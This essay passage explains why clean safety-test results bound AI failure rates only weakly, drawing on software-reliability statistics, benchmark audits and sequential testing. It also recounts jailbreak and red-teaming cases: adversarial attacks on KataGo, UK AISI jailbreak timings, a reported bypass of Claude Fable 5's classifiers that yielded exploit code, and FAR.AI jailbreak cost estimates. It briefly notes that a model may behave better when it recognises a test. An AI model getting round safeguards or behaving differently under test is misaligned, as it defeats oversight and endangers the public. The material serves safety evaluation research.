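If *m* equals *n*, this probability is almost exactly one half, so a clean record is about as likely as not to be followed by an equally long one. After 10,000 clean tests, the chance of no failures in a day of ten million conversations is about one in 1,000, and the expected number of failures that day is about 1,000. For a 95% chance of one clean day, the developer would need about 190 million clean tests.

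A developer could fairly object to the uniform prior. It assumes that an assistant is as likely to fail in more than half of its conversations as in fewer than half, which nobody who had trained and used the assistant would believe. It also assigns a prior probability of one in a million to the developer's claim that the failure rate is below one in a million. The 10,000 clean tests raise that probability to 1%. A prior that gave more weight to low rates would produce a more favourable forecast, but the developer would have to justify that prior.

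### Aircraft software

Engineers ran into these limits decades before anyone tested chatbots. Civil aviation required that catastrophic failure conditions occur less than once in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered this reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that requirements of this kind prompted their earlier paper. In it, they asked whether anyone could show that a piece of software met such requirements.

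Their formula is the predictive one with hours in place of trials. If software has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, an observer with no prior knowledge would give it a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. A 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing.

Littlewood and Strigini also consider an observer who has prior knowledge. In the simplest version of their formula, that knowledge counts as a credit of *b* hours of clean running before the test begins, and the chance becomes (*b* + *t*₀)/(*b* + *t*₀ + *t*). Suppose an observer wants even odds of a million clean hours but can test for only 1,000. The observer then has to start with a credit of 999,000 hours, so almost all of the final confidence was there before the test.

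Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long testers would wait, on average, for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The wait would be more than a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

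They then asked whether testers could save time by repairing each fault they found and projecting the improvement forward. Over six versions of one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08%. At that rate of improvement, the program would have needed 23 repairs to reach the required level, but finding the last of those faults would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that repairs bring diminishing returns because common faults tend to appear first, so each repair usually removes a rarer fault than the last and improves the program by less.

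A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to become confident that it hadn't except to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure. Red teamers who attack, retrain and attack again face the same problem. Unless the developer can show that retraining did no harm elsewhere, only the clean tests since the last change to the system count towards the *n* in the rule of three.

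It is easier to run enough tests on an AI assistant than on aircraft software, because a developer can run many conversations at once and a failure rate of one in a million per conversation is far less demanding than one in a billion per hour. Butler and Finelli accepted that very low rates become measurable when testing is much faster than use. In their most favourable example, a system that receives one input a month, and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, needs only 16 days of testing. But they added that testers must check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. Three million conversations with an AI assistant are therefore useful as tests only if someone can grade them accurately.

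### Driverless cars

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied the same argument to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They found that developers would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries, and concluded that test driving alone would not be enough.

Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes a simple case for self-driving cars. Just to show with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which is three divided by the rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

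The rule can also be used to judge the mileage that operators report today. An operator with 100 million driverless miles and no deaths could claim a rate below three deaths per 100 million miles, which is nearly three times the benchmark. The same mileage is much stronger evidence about more common accidents. For a type of crash 100 times as frequent as a death, 2.75 million miles without one would be enough to match the benchmark for that crash. An operator's mileage can therefore be enough to support a claim about ordinary collisions but not one about deaths. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on the same mailing list, a researcher who had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem complained of claims of great safety "based on seriously inadequate amounts of evidence".

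### What a clean benchmark is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to benchmarks, the fixed sets of test prompts that AI developers use. The paper is an unreviewed preprint from the laboratory of APIsec, a security company. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and goes back to a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand on clean results in medicine.

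Kaur compares two hypotheses about an assistant: that it fails at some rate *p*, or that it fails half as often. The likelihood ratio of a clean benchmark in favour of the safer hypothesis is then

[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If the two hypotheses are failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean run on AdvBench favours the lower rate with a likelihood ratio of 13.7. Someone who started at even odds would now give the higher rate a probability of about 7%. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 1.3 and the probability falls only to 44%. If they are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, the ratio is 1.03, so the clean run has almost no effect.

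The table shows how many clean, independent prompts Kaur's criteria require. The rate in each column is that of the worse hypothesis.

| Result wanted from a clean run | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Under 5% chance that an assistant at this rate passes | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Likelihood ratio of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
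| Likelihood ratio of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Recalculating the table from the formulas gives the same numbers. The 5% row applies the rule of three. The other rows depend on Kaur's choice to compare the assistant with one that fails half as often. Comparing it with one that never fails would roughly halve the numbers in those rows, because the two hypotheses would be easier to tell apart. For example, a likelihood ratio of 10 at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would require about 2,300 prompts instead of 4,602.

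Kaur concludes that benchmarks work well for common failures, but that no benchmark of feasible size can certify the absence of very rare ones. Feasible here means up to 100,000 independent trials. At that size, passing every trial gives a likelihood ratio of two or more only for failure rates of at least about 1.4 in 100,000. The limit of 100,000 assumes a budget that a rich developer might exceed, though writing that many distinct prompts may be harder than paying to run them.

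Kaur says that, at a 1% failure rate and with 520 prompts, a clean run carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single observed failure. The worse assistant would fail about five times in 520 prompts and the better one between two and three times, so both results favour the better one. The likelihood ratio is 13.7 for a clean run and 6.8 for a single failure, and the factor of 1.4 compares their strength on a logarithmic scale. It does not mean that a clean run could outweigh a failure. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, however, a single failure does favour the worse assistant, by a factor of 1.5.

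Kaur also audits eight published test suites, with between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. Seven have more than the 299 prompts needed to give an assistant with a 1% failure rate less than a 5% chance of passing every one. None has the 2,995 needed to do the same for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. An assistant with that lower rate would pass every prompt in AdvBench 59% of the time, and all 313 prompts in another benchmark, StrongREJECT, 73% of the time.

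The suites do worse at comparing two systems, which is necessary to support a claim that a new version is safer than the old one. If a new version of an assistant reduces the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, AdvBench would detect the improvement only 23% of the time, and the largest suite 59% of the time. A developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each version to detect it 80% of the time.

The audit compares sizes. Kaur assumed the failure rates and used only the number of prompts in each suite. One of the eight suites measures how often a system refuses harmless requests, and the largest is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A clean run on either would be little evidence about harmful behaviour, even if the suite were ten times as big.

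A clean result limits the failure rate only for inputs like those in the tests, however large the benchmark. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 messages people had sent to chatbots. On two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Kaur adds that the messages came from ordinary use. Attackers' messages might be closer to the benchmarks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of them. The same problem arises for claims about capabilities in several environments. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, shows when testers can certify a capability in all the environments at once, and that the number of tests required depends on a statistical measure of how much the environments differ.

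### When prompts resemble each other

To produce 10,000 prompts, testers usually write a few hundred templates and vary each one. The variants miss most of the failures that their template misses.

Survey statisticians correct for this with a quantity called the design effect. If the prompts come in families of size *m*, and ρ measures how strongly results within a family agree (0 for no more than chance, 1 for complete agreement), then

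design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

and the effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. Suppose the 10,000 attacks consist of 400 families of 25, with a ρ of only 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the attacks are worth about 2,900 independent ones. By the rule of three, the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.1%, or from 3,000 failures a day to about 10,000.

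Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends a model in which each family has its own failure rate. The difference is considerable in this example. If the families' failure rates follow a beta distribution, the usual choice for such a model, the 10,000 attacks are equivalent to about 4,900 independent ones, and the limit is 0.06%. If ρ is 1, all 25 prompts in a family give the same result, so both methods give 400 independent tests and a limit of 0.75%, or 75,000 failures a day.

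Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how an ordinary report can leave out the correlation. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, and four produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. From these counts, Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate per prompt. But the rate per response matters to users, and Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. On Kaur's reading, anywhere from 4 to 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been harmful, and the model card doesn't give the number. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials, and none with the information needed to correct for correlation.

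Results can also depend on each other across a whole test campaign. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which each trial's outcome may depend on the one before. In the extreme case, every trial repeats the first. If *p* is the probability that a trial fails, the chance of a clean run is then 1 − *p* however long the run is, so a million clean trials provide no more evidence than one. They conclude that assuming independence can make assessments "extremely optimistic".

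Salako and Zhao (2022) find in a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, that more clean tests can even reduce an assessor's confidence. Their model shows why. Suppose an assessor thinks an assistant either fails independently in 1 in 100,000 conversations, or has a failure rate of 1 in 100 but passes or fails every test in any one campaign. The better assistant should fail about ten times in a million trials, and would pass them all less than 0.01% of the time. The worse one would pass them all 99% of the time, so a million clean trials are strong evidence that the assistant is the worse one. A tester who expected ten failures and saw none should check whether something made all the tests give the same result, such as a setting in the test environment or a broken grader.

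### Stopping early

So far this section has assumed that testers fix the number of tests in advance. In practice they watch the results come in and stop when they have seen enough or run out of money, which can badly mislead them. Many statistical tests use a p-value, the probability of results at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis being tested is true. A tester who recalculates the p-value after every trial, and stops as soon as it looks significant, is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

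Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the data. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply one to the claim that an AI system's success rate on a dangerous task is below a stated threshold. The tester updates a likelihood ratio after every trial and stops when the ratio crosses one of two limits. When the system lacks the capability, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-length test with the same guarantees. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also report that several widely cited evaluations that found no dangerous capability used too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

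A sequential test still needs as many clean trials as the rule of three requires. Suppose a tester declares the failure rate to be below 1 in 1,000 after 2,000 clean trials. An assistant with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass 2,000 trials in a row 13.5% of the time, so the tester's chance of being wrong about that assistant is at least 13.5%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the tester needs 2,995 clean trials, whatever the stopping rule. Sequential tests save trials compared with fixed tests that are longer than this because they are designed to tolerate some failures.

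Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing many capabilities at once. Suppose a developer tests for 20 capabilities, each with a 5% chance of a false all-clear. If the system has all 20 at exactly the threshold rate, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false all-clear is 64%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 20. This roughly doubles the number of clean trials needed for each capability, from about three divided by the threshold rate to about six divided by it. Testing 20 capabilities therefore takes about 40 times as many trials as testing one.

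Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) go further in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, letting the tester change both the stopping rule and the choice of tests along the way. Their method works like betting. Suppose an auditor suspects that an AI system is right less than 83% of the time on some group of inputs. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the true figure is 60%. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 2.35, the ratio of the two failure rates (40% and 17%), and each right answer multiplies it by 0.72. The stake stays the same on average if the system is right exactly 83% of the time, and tends to shrink if the system does better. In either case, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the auditor can stop as soon as it does and declare that the system has failed the audit.

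If the system is right 58% of the time on the chosen inputs, the stake reaches 20 after only about 18 answers on average. Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a program that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The program agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. Their automated auditor wasn't told the categories, but it learned to concentrate on the ones where the program did badly.

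Passing a system takes longer. The auditor has to set a budget of tests in advance, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can usefully declare a pass before the budget runs out. A procedure that tried would do no better than ignoring the results and passing 5% of systems at random. This is because an auditor who learns from earlier results might still find the fault with the next test. A pass also means only that this auditor did not find a fault. In simulations where a system did badly on chemistry questions, auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance frequently passed it. Zhou and colleagues warn against calling a system robust in general when only a weak auditor has passed it.

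The experiments looked for faults that affected at least 5% of inputs. An assistant that fails in one conversation in 1,000 would easily pass an audit with those settings. Even if all its failures fell within a group containing 5% of the conversations, it would behave well in 98% of that group's conversations. The method lets a tester stop early after finding a common fault, but it doesn't reduce the number of tests needed to rule out a rare one.

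### Starting from an earlier claim

The remaining way to draw a stronger conclusion from a clean run is to combine it with evidence from before the tests. Bayesian inference allows this, but most assessors could not honestly specify a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only a partial statement that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000". The method then considers every prior consistent with that statement and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the tests.

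Salako and Zhao give the general result, but the worst prior can be worked out by hand. Suppose the assessor wants to show that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and the prior gives 90% probability to rates of 1 in 100,000 or less. Among these rates, 1 in 100,000 makes a clean run least likely, so the worst prior puts the whole 90% there. The other 10% may lie anywhere above 1 in 100,000. The worst prior puts it just above 1 in 10,000, because among the rates that violate the claim, those closest to the limit make a clean run most likely.

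After 10,000 clean trials, Bayes' theorem gives the following calculation:

- A system that fails once in 100,000 trials produces a clean run with probability 0.905, and 0.9 × 0.905 = 0.814.
- A system that fails just over once in 10,000 trials produces one with probability 0.368, and 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.037.
- The confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 is therefore at least 0.814 / (0.814 + 0.037), or 95.7%.

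After 30,000 clean trials, the probability is at least 99.3%. Under the rule of three, 95% confidence in the same limit requires 30,000 clean trials, so the developer needs about two thirds less testing with the prior claim. However, the 95% is a severity, while the 95.7% is a probability that depends on the assessor's 90% being justified.

The gain also depends on the prior claim being stricter than the claim the assessor wants to prove. In the table, the prior confidence stays at 90% and only the failure rate it applies to changes.

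| Rate the assessor is 90% confident of before testing | Confidence in "at most 1 in 10,000" after 10,000 clean trials | After 30,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| At most 1 in 100,000 | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| At most 1 in 20,000 | 93.7% | 97.6% |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 90% |

In the last row, the tests add no confidence. The pessimist can put 90% of the probability at a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above it. Systems with those two rates are equally likely to produce a clean run of any length, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An assessor who says only that they are 90% confident of the claim at issue is therefore still 90% confident after the tests. The assessor's statement allows this prior, although nobody really holds it.

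The method does not specify how to arrive at the 90%. For conventional software, assessors might cite a strict development standard, a formal analysis of the code, or the record of similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini considered how much confidence a development method's record could justify. If every one of *k* earlier products met its target, an observer with no other knowledge should give the next one a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2) of meeting its own. This is the predictive formula with products in place of trials. An AI developer would therefore need eight earlier assistants, all known to have failed no more than once in 100,000 conversations, to reach 90%. Those assistants would also have to be similar enough to the new one for their record to count, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products.

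Kalra and Paddock ignored prior confidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that including it is more realistic, because nobody would develop a driverless car without taking many precautions. But the paper finds that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

The same is true of the assistant that is about to serve ten million conversations a day. Suppose that before testing, its developer can justify 90% confidence that it fails at most once in ten million conversations, which is ten times stricter than the claim of one in a million. After 10,000 clean tests, the worst-case confidence in the one-in-a-million claim rises from 90% to 90.1%. A million clean tests would raise it to 95.7%.

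## How much more is learned when testers try to make the system fail?

Correct answers to ordinary prompts earn little confidence because a faulty assistant answers nearly all of them as well as a sound one does. An expert attacker studies each answer before choosing the next attack, so a faulty assistant is less likely to get through a series of these attacks than a fixed list of prompts. An expert's failure to break the assistant can be stronger evidence that it is sound than thousands of correct answers to ordinary prompts, or almost no evidence at all, depending on how often the same expert breaks other systems.

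### What a failed attack is worth

Kaur compares test procedures by means of two rates. One, written *q*₁, is the probability that the procedure brings out the harm if the system is faulty. The other, *q*₀, is the probability that it does so if the system is acceptable, meaning that it poses a tolerable risk, not that it has no weaknesses. The likelihood ratio of a clean result in favour of the system being acceptable is then

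(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)

Kaur reports this ratio in bits, where each bit doubles the odds.

Suppose an adversarial campaign breaks 90% of faulty systems and 10% of acceptable ones. Acceptable systems survive it nine times as often as faulty ones, so survival multiplies the odds that a system is acceptable by 9, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. If the probability of a fault was 50% before the campaign, it is 10% afterwards. If the faulty system fails on one prompt in 1,000 and the acceptable one on one in 2,000, a passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence.

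If the campaign breaks 85% of acceptable systems instead, a clean result multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by only 1.5, and the probability of a fault falls to 40%. Five independent clean campaigns of this kind give a total of 2.92 bits, less than one clean campaign of the more discriminating kind. If the campaign breaks 90% of both faulty and acceptable systems, a clean result gives no evidence about whether the system is faulty. Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the measure, and they do not describe any real procedure.

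The table applies the formula to Kaur's two campaigns, two more invented ones, and a benchmark of 520 prompts with the failure rates above.

| Procedure | Faulty systems broken | Acceptable systems broken | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Bits | Probability of a fault afterwards, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating campaign | 90% | 10% | 9 | 3.17 | 10% |
| Campaign that breaks most systems | 90% | 85% | 1.5 | 0.58 | 40% |
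| Campaign that almost never misses a fault | 99% | 85% | 15 | 3.91 | 6% |
| Campaign with no false alarms | 50% | 0% | 2 | 1.00 | 33% |
| 520 passive prompts | 41% | 23% | 1.3 | 0.38 | 44% |

The campaign that breaks 99% of faulty systems gives the strongest clean result, even though only 15% of acceptable systems pass it. A clean result from the campaign with no false alarms gives just one bit of evidence, because that campaign misses half the faults. Testers who want clean results to be strong evidence should therefore focus first on reducing missed faults.

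When an attack succeeds, the likelihood ratio in favour of a fault is *q*₁/*q*₀. For the campaign that breaks 90% of faulty systems and 85% of acceptable ones, that ratio is only 1.06. The developer has found a weakness to repair but has learned very little about whether the system is faulty.

### One campaign, one trial

The 3.17 bits apply to the whole campaign. An expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last, has run one trial by Kaur's count, because the probes depend on each other. Counting them as a hundred trials would turn 3.17 bits into 317, an absurd degree of certainty. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the measure in their own favour when counting trials. By this rule, the 2,000 attempts in Reflection's in-house campaign against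 Beam could amount to one trial or several, depending on how much the attackers learned from each other.

Testing only the target system reveals neither *q*₁ nor *q*₀. Measuring *q*₁ requires a system known to be faulty, called a positive control. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their procedures find the fault.

Many controls are needed to show that *q*₁ is high. Suppose independent campaigns find the fault in all five controls. A procedure that finds only 55% of faults would do this 5% of the time, so this result supports a *q*₁ of at least 55% with 95% confidence. If *q*₀ is 10%, a clean result might then provide only one bit of evidence, rather than 3.17. To support a *q*₁ of at least 90% with the same confidence, the testers would need to find the fault in all of 29 controls.

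The fault in the control should also be about as hard to find as the one the testers fear. Testers who get harmful answers from a system with no safeguards have shown that they can recognise a harmful answer, but not that they can find a small gap in working safeguards. A rate measured on the control also doesn't carry over to a target that behaves better when it recognises a test. Estimating *q*₀ is even harder because it requires a system the testers know is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for *q*₀, which gives a lower limit for the strength of the evidence.

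### Comparing attack success rates

Developers more often publish an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counted as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that these rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them, such as that one system is safer than another. They liken many red-teaming comparisons to calling a new medical treatment better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

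Attack success rates are easy to misread when testers make different numbers of attempts. Suppose testers attack one assistant once per harmful request and succeed 5% of the time. Other testers attack a second assistant 50 times per request and count a success if any attempt works. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of working, they will report a success rate of 64%. The second assistant looks 13 times as vulnerable, although a single attack on it is less than half as likely to work.

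Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. Each success rate estimates an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, what the attackers want and what resources they have. The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that these probabilities are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that the tests measure them accurately. A precisely defined result may still not matter. They give the example of defining misbehaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus", which testers could measure perfectly but which has nothing to do with safety.

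Kaur also points out that the attack success rate for the same system will change if the testers change the attack procedure or the scoring rule. A fall in the rate between two versions of an assistant may therefore mean that the assistant improved or that the attacks got worse. Running the same attacks on both versions helps to tell which, unless the developer trained the newer version on those attacks.

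### A Go program with an excellent record

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, had survived an enormous amount of testing and still had a serious weakness. It had learned by playing millions of games against itself, and by 2022 it was far stronger than any human player. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. The final version of their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, reports that the attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacking program was weak enough at Go that human amateurs could beat it. It defeated KataGo by leading it into blunders that strong opponents had no reason to provoke. Human experts also learned to use the strategy without a computer's help.

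In Kaur's terms, ordinary games against strong opponents had a very low *q*₁ for this fault. More of them would have added almost nothing.

KataGo's developers then trained it on the kinds of positions it had been losing. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defended programs withstood the old attacks, but none withstood new attackers trained against them. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variants of the original one, so the defences had not fixed even a weakness their designers knew about.

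These results are no longer current, and they concern only one game. The attackers could play as many games as they liked, and KataGo could not ban a suspicious opponent, whereas the operator of an AI assistant can ban a suspicious user. FAR.AI, a Berkeley nonprofit whose researchers took part in both studies, has since run automated attacks on the safeguards of language models, and some of those safeguards withstood them.

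### From ten minutes to seven hours

A jailbreak is a technique for getting past an AI system's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading systems, calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers systems released up to October 2025, says the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable system with no safeguards.

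Given that record, how long the institute's experts take to break a system is more informative than whether they can. Their success does not separate good systems from bad ones, because *q*₁ and *q*₀ are both close to 1. The institute compared two systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a vulnerability that was already public. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack, about 40 times the effort. If the testers had stopped after an hour, only the second system would have passed.

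The figure of 40 is a rough estimate. If each time comes from one campaign and the chance of success is constant from minute to minute, two equally strong systems would produce a ratio at least this large in the second one's favour about 2% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, but the 95% interval for the true ratio, on the same assumptions, runs from just above 1 to about 1,600. Davies (2025) calls time to break "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work.

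The comparison also comes from one of the best-defended areas. Davies reports that another system took about five hours to break on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Recent systems from different companies took between about 30 minutes and about five hours to break. More capable systems are not necessarily harder to attack. In a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies and UK AISI both attribute most of the improvement in robustness to the effort companies put into defences.

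Automated attacks have since defeated some safeguards that had withstood long testing by human experts. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) still write in the July edition of the Singapore Consensus that people can consistently get around the safeguards against biological and chemical misuse. Their judgement is about available systems in general, and two of the most recent systems have a better record.

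### What Claude Fable 5 had passed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its underlying model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that an older, less capable system, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer requests on sensitive topics. Anthropic tuned the safeguards to also catch some harmless requests, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

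According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic's head of product management said Fable 5 had gone through internal safety evaluations and red teaming, as well as external adversarial testing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports the company's figure of more than 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. SecurityWeek attributes those hours to a bug bounty, in which outsiders earn rewards for finding flaws, and also reports that independent red teamers found no critical bypass.

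Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company's staff, the US government, UK AISI and private organisations together spent thousands of hours red teaming without finding a universal jailbreak. Quartz reported the same claim, but the figures all come from Anthropic. The statement does not give the rate at which the same testers would have found such a jailbreak in a system that had one.

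On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that was available to selected organisations. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the controls followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and had written code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

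Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous. It repeated the exploit demonstration with eight other systems, including some much weaker ones, and all of them succeeded. In its view, the bypass had only got through the safety margin, meaning requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block as a precaution. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion. It also says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong.

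The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter against the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the filter blocks that technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

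The bypass was consistent with the test results. Testers had looked for a universal jailbreak, and on 30 June Anthropic still knew of none. The pre-release results supported a claim about broad bypasses but included no rate for narrow ones. Anthropic had also said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. Still, a customer who had taken "thousands of hours" to mean that nobody would get past the safeguards would have been wrong within three days.

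### The price of an attack

In July, FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four leading systems and estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak for each. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyber attacks. The tests used several hundred thousand prompts.

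| System | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every domain tested, $24 in cyber alone |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, estimated at more than $14,000 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | None found, estimated at more than $14,000 |

Because every system faced the same attacks under the same conditions, this comparison avoids several of the faults that Chouldechova and colleagues describe. The two weaker systems also served as a kind of positive control. The attacks found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in them, so the clean results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not due to a broken test. However, FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known class with a known defence, so the controls do not show how often the attacks would find an unfamiliar weakness.

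The $14,000 is a lower limit for the attacker assumed in FAR.AI's main figures, who makes little effort and uses FAR.AI's tools. For some systems, an expert attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and it warns that failing to find a universal jailbreak in a system does not certify the system as secure.

These dollars can't be converted into UK AISI's hours, because the dollar figure describes an automated search by a low-effort attacker and the hours describe an expert's work. The organisations also use "universal" differently. An attack that succeeded on 70% of requests about cyber attacks would not count as universal for FAR.AI, but it might well count for Anthropic, which refers to unblocking "a wide range of cyber capabilities". Three reports of "no universal jailbreak" may therefore describe different findings.

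### Is rising effort evidence of robustness?

These cases suggest that surviving adversarial tests supports a lower limit on the effort that known methods need to break a system. It does not show that the system has no weakness. Kaur contrasts clean results with failures as evidence about the claim that no procedure could bring out a certain harm. For rare failures, a clean result is almost as probable if the claim is false as if it is true, however many trials the testers run. One reproduced failure, from a procedure with a 5% chance of a false alarm, is evidence against the claim by a factor of 20.

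This is too pessimistic about well-understood faults. If positive controls show that a campaign finds 99% of faults of a certain kind, passing it is good evidence that the system has no fault of that kind. But nobody can build a control for an attack nobody has thought of. KataGo's defenders could test their programs against the attack they knew, and some passed.

The lower limit can also drop sharply. Of the two systems that UK AISI compared, testers broke one in 10 minutes because its vulnerability was already public. The attack on the other took seven hours to invent, but once someone publishes it, other people can reuse it far more quickly unless the developer has fixed the fault. Anthropic could add a filter to Fable 5 within weeks because it runs the system on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight system can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

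A defender of red teaming could reply that the rising effort is itself inductive evidence. If experts needed 10 minutes in one year and seven hours in the next, and then found nothing in thousands of hours, it seems unreasonable to say that the evidence shows only what past attackers failed to do. This reply is somewhat persuasive, especially since UK AISI's testers presumably became more skilled as the time they needed increased. The increase also matters in practice, even if every system can eventually be broken. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems give society time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available.

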